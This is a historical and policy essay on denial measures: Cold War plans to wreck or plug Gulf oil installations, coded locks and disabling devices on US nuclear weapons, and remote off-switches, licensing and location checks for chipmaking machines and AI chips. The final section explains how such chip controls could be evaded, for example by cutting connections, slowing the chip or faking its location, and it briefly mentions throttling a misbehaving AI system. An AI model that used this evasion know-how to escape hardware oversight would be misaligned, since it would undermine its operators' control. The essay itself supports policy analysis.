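| Qatar | Company volunteers | Due during 1953 | Bought but not packed | No plan |
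| Iraq | British engineers and company volunteers | Complete, except for a new plant at Basra | To arrive by air with the troops | No plan |
| Iran | Royal Air Force | Bombing only | Bombs | No plan |

In the four countries under American responsibility, no site had explosives, finished plans and a fully cooperative company at the same time. Aramco had the explosives but had stopped working on the plans, while Bahrain and Kuwait had the plans but were still waiting for the explosives. The company in Qatar had too few technical staff to draw up a plan.

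Aramco estimated that demolition would take 48 hours, half of it to brief the crews and half to do the work. Bahrain Petroleum thought that 100 men with no previous briefing could finish in one to two days. But Aramco would not promise that the men would be available. Because the companies refused to organise demolition crews, an official would have asked employees to volunteer after war had begun and the evacuation was under way. The State Department admitted that this might work less well than using trained crews.

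The demolition order might have taken a long time to arrive. For Bahrain, the Secretary of State would consult the British and then notify the consul general at Dhahran, who would notify the Political Resident, Britain's senior official in the Gulf. In Kuwait and Qatar, the Americans planned the demolitions but the British would give the final order. At the London talks, officials recommended that each government seek the other's agreement before ordering demolition in its own area, and that both simplify the procedure as far as possible. The British warned that an enemy advance in Iraq might leave no time for consultation.

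American officials were doubtful about giving a field commander authority in advance to order the denial. The companies favoured a commander's order partly because they thought it would strengthen their legal claim to compensation. They wanted the order for their shareholders' sake, much as an engineer at Remagen wanted a written order to protect himself from a court martial.

By August 1953 the State Department could no longer assume that Aramco's plans were up to date or that the company still had people trained to carry them out. The department wanted the military to take over. The Joint Chiefs offered the use of the Dhahran airfield and suggested putting an Aramco employee who was a reserve officer on active duty when the time came, but they still thought the original idea of using company staff was sound.

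### From destruction towards plugging

The oil had also become more valuable to the countries planning to destroy it. By 1953 the United States was importing about 600,000 barrels a day more than it exported, and Europe was using far more oil than in 1948. The National Security Council's *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953), a draft known as NSC 176, prioritises saving the oil for later use over a general effort to keep it from the enemy. According to the draft, the Soviet Union was unlikely to be able to use the oil outside the region, so the main military purpose of denial was to stop an invading army from refuelling locally.

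NSC 176 also admits that the United States could not continue to make denial plans in Saudi Arabia because Aramco would not cooperate without Saudi consent. It proposes that the Secretary of State seek that consent when appropriate, and that the military do the work if war came first. President Eisenhower approved the resulting policy, NSC 5401, in 1954. According to Everly, it put more emphasis on plugging wells quickly, kept the ground demolitions and added air strikes as a last resort.

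Officials never really solved the timing problem with plugging. An army advancing at 40 kilometres a day would cover 1,200 to 2,400 kilometres in the 30 to 60 days that the 1948 study allowed. Dhahran is about 1,300 kilometres from what was then the Soviet border. The Secretary of State would therefore have had to order the plugging before an invasion or in its first days, although the policy allowed it only when a field was as good as lost. Hart thought plugging would take too long if a Soviet army was advancing quickly, but L.T. Weathers, the former army engineer who coordinated the plan for Aramco, told Everly and Crumpley that his colleagues had devised a workable method.

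Extra equipment probably shortened the job. Everly gives a later estimate of a week or more, so if the enemy advanced at the same speed, the crews would have had to start while it was at least 280 kilometres away. That might have been possible in Saudi Arabia, unless Soviet paratroops arrived first, but the British did not expect to have a week in Iraq. Plugging only some of the wells would still have been worthwhile, because each plug would protect some of the oil, whereas an army may still be able to cross a half-demolished bridge.

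The British also objected that plugging wells in Iraq would achieve little while an invader could bring drilling rigs from Iran and drill new wells. American officials then asked whether plugging wells further south was worthwhile if nobody was going to plug those in Iran or Iraq. This was a fair question about keeping oil from the enemy, but it had less force if the purpose was to preserve the reservoirs, since each country's oil would still be there after the war.

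Selective demolition had a similar weakness. Prussing's method would leave most of a refinery standing so that Aramco could restart it after the Soviets left. The British expected a retreating enemy to destroy the rest anyway, as did George Weber, a junior National Security Council staff member who reviewed the policy in 1956. They may well have been right, but if an American crew had destroyed everything first, there would have been no chance of a quick recovery.

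Aramco seems to have resumed some cooperation after 1953. William Chandler, then vice-president of its pipeline subsidiary, Tapline, told Everly that supervisors had trained to disable the pumping stations and had kept plastic explosives in footlockers under their beds. In early 1953, officials had still considered it too great a security risk to store explosives at the stations.

### The British study of nuclear bombing

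A coup backed by Britain and the United States installed a friendlier Iranian government in 1953, and a group of Western companies again ran most of Iran's oil industry. But by 1955 both Iran and Iraq had refineries under government control, and Britain could not ask those governments to prepare them for demolition without revealing the denial policy. British commanders doubted that ordinary bombs would be enough to disable the refineries, because German refineries had been hard to knock out during the Second World War.

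The British Chiefs of Staff therefore endorsed a report that called nuclear bombardment the "most complete method" of destroying oil installations. Britain was only beginning to build its own nuclear arsenal, and ministers allowed the Chiefs to ask whether the United States would use some of its weapons in Iran. British and American officials discussed the request in London in early 1956. Everly found no American reaction in the meeting's records. A later British memorandum still described American nuclear action as the only feasible method in Iran for the near future.

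Prussing then visited Iran and concluded that ground demolition could still work. The British Chiefs of Staff Committee noted in its 1956 minutes that more Americans were now working there, which made ground demolition more likely "as opposed to destruction by nuclear bombing". The British also cited this as a reason to make the United States responsible for Iran. They were refusing to take over more of the planning until the two governments agreed on who would pay.

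Nuclear bombing seems to have remained a proposal, and Everly does not report that either government assigned weapons to it. Britain's secrecy helped lead to the proposal. Because Britain would not approach the governments that controlled the refineries, it had no people at those sites, and the remaining methods were much more destructive than removing a few parts from a pump.

### Planning without the host's consent

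The case for keeping the plan secret was serious. A king who knew about it could have forbidden it, and the Soviet army might then have captured a working refinery. News of the plan might also have made an invasion more likely by suggesting that the West would not fight for the region. Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research group, describes the idea of destroying another country's industry as jarring. It adds that the planners saw themselves as protecting the Gulf states from a harsh occupation as well as securing Western oil.

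Some American officials had doubts at the time. Everly and Crumpley describe a 1950 meeting that ended in serious doubt about whether to proceed, because morale in Iran and elsewhere would suffer if people there learned of the plan. That November, a State Department analysis pointed out that the United States would have to work with "the peoples we plan to abandon in war" afterwards. The Saudis would have had no say in when the demolition started, how much of their income it cost or what compensation followed. The plan would also have endangered Saudi workers at the refinery, and only a few of their American colleagues fully knew about it.

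The United States could have asked local governments to consent to one part of the plan, the plugging of wells. In early 1952 all the companies said they could explain plugging to those governments without endangering their concessions. Plugging would have kept the oil in the ground for the Saudis as well as for Aramco. Asking would have invited awkward questions about what else the Americans had prepared, but those questions would have been much worse if a Saudi employee had found the explosives first. A government that discovered a hidden way to disable AI chips in its own datacentres would have similar reason to distrust the supplier.

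The National Security Archive concludes that the region's governments apparently never learned of the plan from their allies. IranWire reports that the United States at first meant to inform Ibn Saud but feared how he would react. Hart suspected that someone had told the Saudis, though he had no proof.

### The end of the company plan

In 1956 the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA proposed to continue the policy almost unchanged. Weber wanted to abandon it. He argued that it covered only a war with the Soviet Union, although Arab nationalism now threatened Western oil too, and that more demolition training at the companies made a leak more likely. Eisenhower did not cancel the policy, but he approved a very different version in 1957.

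The National Security Council's *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* (1957), known as NSC 5714, limits the destruction of oil facilities to direct military action in a war or when an enemy is about to seize the area. The State Department had concluded that secret demolition by civilian agencies was impracticable. The new policy called for plugging wells in cooperation with the companies and local governments, and helping them protect the installations against sabotage and air attack. This was close to what Aramco had asked for in 1952. No declassified paper shows that any local government agreed to take part.

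Bill Otto, who had managed Aramco's demolition planning, destroyed the company's explosives on instructions, in a blast that rattled windows miles away. He also collected the explosives from under the beds at Tapline, which relieved Chandler because the Saudis regarded the pipeline as theirs. In 1963 the White House asked the State Department whether NSC 5714 was still American policy, and Everly found no reply in the file. Hart still mistakenly believed in 1996 that the plan had ended soon after he left Dhahran in 1951.

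## Locks and disabling devices on nuclear weapons

The American oil plan depended on company employees who might not have volunteered and on explosives that had not reached every site. The United States built the means of denial into its nuclear weapons. Engineers began fitting them with coded locks in the early 1960s and later added devices that can ruin a weapon without exploding it. The locks have been in service longer than any other denial measure described so far, although no thief or mutinous ally is known to have tried to defeat one.

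### A sentry with a carbine

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American nuclear programme, inspected 15 weapons sites in eight NATO countries. The law required the United States to keep custody of its weapons in peacetime, including those that allied aircraft would carry in wartime. The committee concluded that this custody was largely fictional.

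Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has compiled a history of the locks from open sources that describes what the visitors found at a German airfield. A fighter stood on the runway with working nuclear weapons on board and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) relates the same episode.

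Agnew's advice amounted to an improvised denial plan that gave a teenager advance authority to carry it out. The committee wanted something more dependable. It proposed new ways of arming and disarming weapons, and suggested that American forces keep their own vehicles for evacuating warheads and their own means of destroying them.

The committee's staff worried more about Turkey than about Germany, because the Turkish army had overthrown the government in May 1960. They told the State Department that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had twice almost ordered the weapons out of the country during the coup. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, Norstad replied that officers had only done a routine check that the evacuation plans were up to date.

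### The order of June 1962

President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The order covered weapons assigned to American forces as well as those meant for allies. The locks became known as permissive action links. They interrupt the arming process so that nobody can arm a weapon without the right numerical code.

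Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims in an attached memo. A lock could stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully protect against seizure, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed a mechanism for this.

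The programme was a compromise because Kennedy wanted it quickly. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. Some older bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs and for several short-range weapons in safes that could destroy their contents. The smallest weapon, the Davy Crockett, had no solution yet. Wiesner expected the work to take until August 1964, and the government asked Congress for $23.3 million.

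The lock separated possession of the weapon from the authority to use it. Commanders could keep the number that opened it at any level, from a distant headquarters down to the American officer guarding the weapon. Wiesner pointed out that if the president released the number to that officer in a crisis, the weapon would be as ready as one without a lock.

Some weapons already had locks by the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. The United States controlled their warheads, and Turkey controlled the missiles. According to Bellovin, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on Kennedy's orders, instructed the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. This was the older kind of denial plan, and it depended on the commander reaching the missiles in time.

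### Always and never

Sandia National Laboratories, which helped design the safety devices, made a documentary about them called *Always/Never*. The title refers to two requirements. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and it must never explode through accident, equipment failure, human error or malice. Most measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet.

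The W47, a warhead for submarine missiles, contained a safety wire that had to be removed before the warhead would work. After long storage, the wire tended to break during removal. Bellovin writes that for a time, much of the American submarine fleet carried defective warheads because of this wire, which was meant to prevent accidents.

The Joint Chiefs made a similar objection to the locks, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough given their purpose. A government task force feared that communications in NATO Europe were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorise their use. Even the Joint Committee, which had recommended electronic devices, warned against fitting them to every weapon before the forces had some experience of using them.

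Wiesner answered that any unit able to receive an order to fire could receive the code with it. This works for a crew that would have waited for the order anyway, but not for a commander whom the president has authorised in advance to act if Washington is destroyed, unless that commander already holds the codes. Declassified documents confirm that presidents delegated such authority. A government that uses locks must therefore also decide how far down the chain of command to send the codes, and the crews of atomic demolition munitions near the German border would have needed theirs within hours.

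The armed forces eventually accepted the locks because locked weapons were much safer to disperse. In a crisis, they wanted to move weapons out of their storage sites so that an enemy could not destroy or capture them all at once. The Joint Chiefs had been wrong to assume that a safety device could only reduce readiness.

The navy remained an exception. Foreign troops were unlikely to capture a submarine, no ally had custody of its weapons, and messages to a submerged boat were slow and unreliable. A coded lock would have done little good and might have left the whole submarine force unable to fire. The navy relied instead on procedures that needed several keys and most of the crew, and added a coded control to its missile submarines only in the 1990s.

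### The eight zeros

The best-known story about these locks concerns Minuteman, a long-range missile that the US Air Force keeps in silos. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. When Congress asked whether this was true, the military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

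Blair (2015) answered with the air force's own documents. According to the 1973 technical manual, the eight code wheels on the launch panel normally stood at zero. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch beside them but none for entering a code. A new manual in March 1978 added that step. The most telling evidence comes from the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. According to that history, the command needed in 1977 to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that they could no longer launch independently. From then on, the code would arrive with the order to fire.

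The air force may be right in a narrow sense, if it regards the zeros as a neutral setting rather than a code. But according to its own history, the crews had what they needed to unlock the missiles, so only procedures prevented an unauthorised launch, chiefly a rule that two people must always be present and watching each other.

Blair also accused the air force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 order. This accusation is less convincing, because the order concerned weapons in NATO commands. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that more than a year later, officials were still waiting for a feasibility study before making a decision about the missile.

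The air force finally made the change to save money. It wanted fewer launch crews, which meant longer hours, so it wanted to let one officer sleep on duty. Blair says crews had already been doing this for years. With only one officer awake, the two-person rule no longer protected the missiles, so the air force had to rely on the lock.

Before then, crews had crude means of stopping a launch that nobody had ordered. If a missile appeared to be launching by itself, the crew could put it through a calibration that held it for about two hours and forty minutes. According to Blair, security teams also parked a truck on top of the silo, hoping it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid slid open. They did this several times during the Cold War, sometimes because of a false reading on the panel.

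### Limited tries and disabling commands

Later locks dealt with the problem Wiesner had left open, in part by limiting the number of tries. After too many wrong codes, the weapon disables itself, and with the more advanced locks it must go back to the factory before it will work again. This prevents a captor from trying every combination. However, an authorized crew could also disable the weapon by entering wrong codes under stress, which is a form of false activation.

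Another addition, command disablement, lets someone with the proper code disable the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, says that it disables critical components of the warhead without a nuclear explosion. The manual also describes active protection, in which the weapon detects tampering and disables itself without an order. This is close to what Wiesner had asked for.

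The newer devices spread slowly. In 1981, nearly two decades after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

Estimates of the locks' strength differ too. Two specialists whom Bellovin quotes wrote in 1987 that even a captor with drawings and the skills of a national laboratory would probably fail to detonate a weapon with the most advanced lock. In 1976, an admiral had told Congress only that the locks reduced the probability of an unauthorised explosion. The 1996 manual says that coded locks "delay" unauthorised use. Because the designs are secret, outsiders cannot determine how strong the locks are, but a guard force should assume that they only delay unauthorised use.

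### What happens when communications fail

A coded lock fails closed, meaning the weapon stays unusable until a code arrives, so cutting the telephone lines or killing the guards does not help a thief. Command disablement, by contrast, leaves the weapon unchanged until somebody gives the order. If the order has to come from a distant headquarters and the lines are down, the weapon is not disabled. Someone at the site who already holds the code can still disable it, but only if they have the authority and the nerve to act before the captors arrive.

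| Device | What makes the weapon unusable | If communications are lost | The mistake to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | It is locked from the start | Still works, but the owner cannot use the weapon either | The code does not arrive in a war |
| Command disablement | Someone gives the command | Works only if people on site can and will act | A premature or forged command |
| Active protection | The weapon detects tampering | Still works | A fault that looks like tampering |

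The sentry in Germany and the garrison at Remagen had only the equivalent of command disablement. Locks work better against a surprise seizure, but an enemy who cuts communications can leave the owner unable to use the weapons. American planners therefore worried about keeping the codes in too few places as well as too many. Some air bases hold encrypted codes and rank them among the first things to destroy in an emergency, so the codes need their own denial plan.

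Failing closed also suits bombs especially well because they are normally kept in storage. A bridge or refinery that stopped whenever a message failed to arrive would cause constant disruption, and AI chips that need a regularly renewed licence have the same problem. Even a bomb has to be unlocked when it might be needed. Crews of B-1 bombers on nuclear alert unlocked their weapons before take-off, then relied on a separate coded switch that prevented the aircraft from releasing them.

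### Greece and Turkey, 1974 and 1975

On 15 July 1974 Greece's military government organised a coup in Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, and they seemed about to go to war with each other.

The Department of Defense's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a chapter of its official history, describes an order that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave when the Turkish troops landed. The order covered aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece, but censors have blacked out what American forces were to do. Most likely, they were to take nuclear weapons off the aircraft and missiles. Around the same time, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured".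 According to the official history, Washington received reports that the Turks were not cooperating fully.

Twelve years after Kennedy's order, many of the weapons may still have had no coded lock. Bellovin takes this from a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former air force secretary. Reed wrote that the defence secretary discovered the locks were missing when two NATO members fought in 1974, and that some of their commanders wanted the weapons. Reed did not name the countries, but Greece and Turkey are the obvious candidates. It took another two years to install all the locks. If Reed is right, the United States relied on guards, hurried orders and its allies' restraint to keep the weapons secure during the crisis.

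Seizure of the weapons became a worry again in 1975, after Congress stopped military aid to Turkey and the Turkish government responded by closing American installations. At a White House meeting that August, Schlesinger discussed how to get the weapons out without a "nasty incident", according to a record published by the National Security Archive. He proposed telling the Turks that there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons.

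General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that a couple of Turks had already wandered into what were probably the storage areas. He also said that if the American officer in charge of a site could not reach anyone outside, the officer could decide to start shooting. Brown wanted to limit this to an obvious raid. The standing instruction was an ordinary emergency firing order, like the one General Botsch gave at Remagen, but here two lost Turkish soldiers and a dead telephone line could have started a gun battle between allies over nuclear weapons. A good lock makes such an order less necessary because it gives the officer time to find out what is happening.

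### Incirlik, July 2016

Incirlik air base in southern Turkey belongs to the Turkish air force, which shares it with American units. In 2016 it held about 50 American B61 nuclear bombs, according to unofficial reports summarised for Congress in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016). The bombs were in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, behind a double fence that the Americans had improved the year before. The nuclear weapons analyst Hans Kristensen estimated that about 130 people guarded them full time (Los Angeles Times, *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up*, 2016).

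On the night of 15 July, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government, and some of the plotters were at Incirlik. A Turkish tanker took off from the base to refuel the jets that would bomb the parliament in Ankara. The control tower lost power while American aircraft it was supposed to guide home were over Syria and Iraq. According to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016), the Turkish base commander begged the Americans for asylum, but they refused.

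The authorities sealed the base for several hours the next day and stopped flights from leaving. WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) reports the arrest of the commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and 11 other service members from the base. Outside power did not return until 22 July. Backup generators powered the base during those six days and American aircraft resumed their missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*.

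Nobody is known to have gone near the bombs during the coup, but it is still a useful case because so much around them failed at once. The Turkish commander had apparently sided with the plotters, and the Turkish government, which had good reason to ground the base's aircraft, controlled the electricity and the gates. A plan that depended on Turkish help, or on flying the bombs out that Saturday, would have been in serious trouble. The locks depended on neither, and they would have stayed closed even if the Americans had lost contact with Washington, although there is no sign that this happened.

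Woolf reports that most experts considered the bombs secure, and that thieves would have struggled to move such heavy weapons without the right equipment. But the vaults and locks are meant to delay intruders until American forces can retake the site, which works against a gang or a rebel battalion. If the Turkish state had wanted the bombs, 130 guards could not have held out for long, and the nearest reinforcements would have been in other countries. The captors could then have worked on the locks for months, so the Americans would have needed to disable the bombs before losing them. That would have required either an order or an officer willing to ruin dozens of nuclear weapons inside an allied country without one.

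The surest remedy was to remove the bombs in a quiet period, but that might have made Turkey doubt the American commitment to its defence, and any new host would have had to agree to take them. By 2019 relations were in crisis again, this time over Syria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent* argued that the United States had waited so long that it could no longer make the weapons safe without appearing to abandon Turkey.

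## Disabling chips and chipmaking machines from a distance

Chip factories and datacentres, unlike stored nuclear bombs, have to run every day. The proposals for denying them to an enemy mostly leave them working until something goes wrong. The proposals also depend heavily on private companies.

### The threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the datacentre chips sold by NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. Its most advanced plants are in Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that the United States and Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants if China invaded.

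McKinney and Harris thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they looked for a way to make the island not worth conquering. In 2020, Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips China used. Losing TSMC would have stopped much of China's high-tech industry during a war.

The threat would deter Chinese leaders only if they believed it, and they would have good reason to doubt it. A Taiwanese president facing defeat might spare the plants for the people who had to live there afterwards, as the Ruhr managers did in 1945. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was confirmed, but somebody would still have to confirm it. A Chinese analyst had told them that the Chinese military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours, which would leave very little time to tell a landing from an exercise or a blockade.

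Their precedent was Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but it was buying the ore from Sweden, so it had another reason to stay out.

American critics doubted that the threat would add much deterrence. In a podcast on the article *Broken Nest*, Cliff (2022) summarises a reply by Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who argued that the loss of the chip industry would be minor compared with the economic damage of the war itself. Cliff largely agrees, because China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year and a war would probably end that trade anyway. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead.

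Taiwanese officials rejected the idea too. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that nobody needed to blow up TSMC, because it could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment and parts. In March 2023 Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said that the United States and its allies would never let the plants fall into Chinese hands, and compared the case to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. The comparison was not reassuring for Taiwan, because Britain had attacked a recent ally that went on to keep its promise not to let the Germans take its ships. That May, after an American congressman mentioned the idea of blowing up TSMC, Defence Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate it.

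### Switching off the machines

Much of the equipment Chen had in mind comes from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reports that ASML and TSMC both have ways to disable these machines. American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a version of the same story, mentions that the Netherlands had run simulations.

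All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the companies declined to comment. The claim is plausible because ASML already services its machines partly over a network. But nobody has said publicly how the shutdown works, or whether ASML has tested it on a working machine or could reverse it after a false alarm.

It is also unclear who has the authority to order a shutdown. ASML's managers would apparently control the switch, but they operate under Dutch law, the machines belong to TSMC, and the American government has been pressing for a solution. An ASML executive in the Netherlands might have a few hours to decide, based on conflicting news reports, whether to cripple one of the company's largest customers. Unless the governments have privately agreed on who gives the order, the executive could receive contradictory instructions from the Dutch, Taiwanese and American governments.

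A remote command also has to reach the machine, and China could cut the undersea cables first. Even without the command, the plants might stop, though more slowly. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for chemicals, spare parts and software. The Japanese restarted the Palembang refineries with local crude oil, but the captors of an advanced chip plant would need hundreds of specialised products from countries that would probably be at war with them or sanctioning them.

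This would work without anyone having to trigger it, and a false alarm would do no damage. But stocks of parts and chemicals could keep some production lines, especially older ones, running for a while, and the supplier countries would have to maintain their embargo for years. Congress is already considering a peacetime version. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the MATCH Act would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

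### A chip that needs a licence

AI chips are harder to starve than the plants that make them. Once installed, they can run for years on electricity, cooling and occasional replacement parts. The licensed chips that Petrie and other researchers propose would get round this by stopping unless somebody kept renewing the licence. In general terms, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a public key into the chip, a number the chip uses to check digital signatures. A licensing authority keeps the matching private key, or signing key, which is needed to produce those signatures.
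2. When its licence is running low, the chip generates a random number, and the operator sends that number to the authority.
3. The authority decides whether to renew. If it agrees, it signs a message containing the random number and the amount of work the chip may do.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number. An old licence, or one meant for another chip, contains the wrong number and fails.
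5. The chip counts its work and stops, or slows down severely, when the allowance runs out.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which the allowance is a number of arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second uses about 6 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At half speed the same allowance lasts two weeks, so a captor could keep the chip running longer by slowing it down. A licence that expired on a set date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its captor could not tamper with.

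Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* spreads the check across thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a circuit the chip needs, so that a captor could not bypass it at a single point. Each request would send only about 10 kilobytes out of the datacentre, but even that may worry operators who keep their machines disconnected from outside networks to prevent leaks.

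Unlike a licence, a stop command must reach the chip to shut it down, like the disabling commands on nuclear weapons. A captor can therefore keep the chip running by cutting its connection. But a stop command can work within seconds, while a licence may have weeks left before it expires. A network fault also doesn't stop a healthy chip that is only waiting for commands. A chip could use both a licence and a stop command.

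*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that slows AI work gradually. That seems sensible for an AI system misbehaving in its owner's building. After a capture, the owner has less reason to spare the other work, although the datacentre's customers may include local hospitals.

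### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Other proposals would determine where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down its location.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond can produce an error that large. The method therefore cannot reliably tell neighbouring datacentres apart, and it cannot show who is using a chip. A well-resourced adversary might also be able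 to fake a chip's location.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American inspectors. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool. It gave no starting date and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused.

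The Chip Security Act would require such checks. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers. The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

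The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The day before, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Faisal notes that Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism for checking whether somebody has illegally diverted an exported chip, but it would not give anyone an off-switch. Periodic visits by auditors would count as a checking mechanism, so manufacturers might not have to change the chips at all.

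### How much of this exists

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a more ambitious design that Petrie and three colleagues described in 2024. It would place a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor would check the chip's activity against a set of rules and could block anything that broke them. The parties to an agreement could change the rules later, so chips sold under one treaty could be used to enforce a later one.

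Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, list FlexHEGs among the technical requirements for a halt. They grade each requirement by readiness. High means that no technological hurdle remains, medium means that the requirement still needs significant effort, and low means that no working prototype exists and important aspects are still undefined. The table gives the grades that matter most for seized chips.

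| Requirement | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting datacentres periodically | High |
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the datacentre | High |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Location tracking built into chips | Low |
| Restricting use through mechanisms in chips | Low |
| Checking that new chips contain those mechanisms | Low |
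| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

Most of the highly graded measures need a cooperative operator or access to the site, and a captor would allow neither. The low grade for location tracking now looks too pessimistic because NVIDIA has a tool in use, although it relies on customers willing to run it.

Enforcement mechanisms have advanced less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey cited in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), found that they were still largely policy proposals. The survey gives the example of a chip that could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of approved chips. This would stop a captor from combining chips from several raids into one large machine. Chips with fast connections already exist, but none have this restriction. Petrie expects a new chip to take years to design and even longer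 to replace the older ones.

### NVIDIA's objections and the Chinese inquiry

In August 2025 NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which said its chips had no such features and should never have them. The company argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control and a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also argued that a kill switch would create a single point of failure, which good security uses several layers to avoid. NVIDIA's chips also run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

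Its historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993. The government kept copies of the keys so that it could listen in. Researchers found serious flaws, including one that let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access, and the project failed. A captor would look for the same kind of flaw in licensed chips.

Some of NVIDIA's objections are easy to answer. A law could exempt medical scanners and cars and cover only chips used in large datacentres. A licence that the buyer knows about and renews every few weeks is not a secret backdoor, and it need not give anyone access to the buyer's data. NVIDIA's argument about a single point of failure is much stronger, because it applies equally to a mechanism that everyone knows about.

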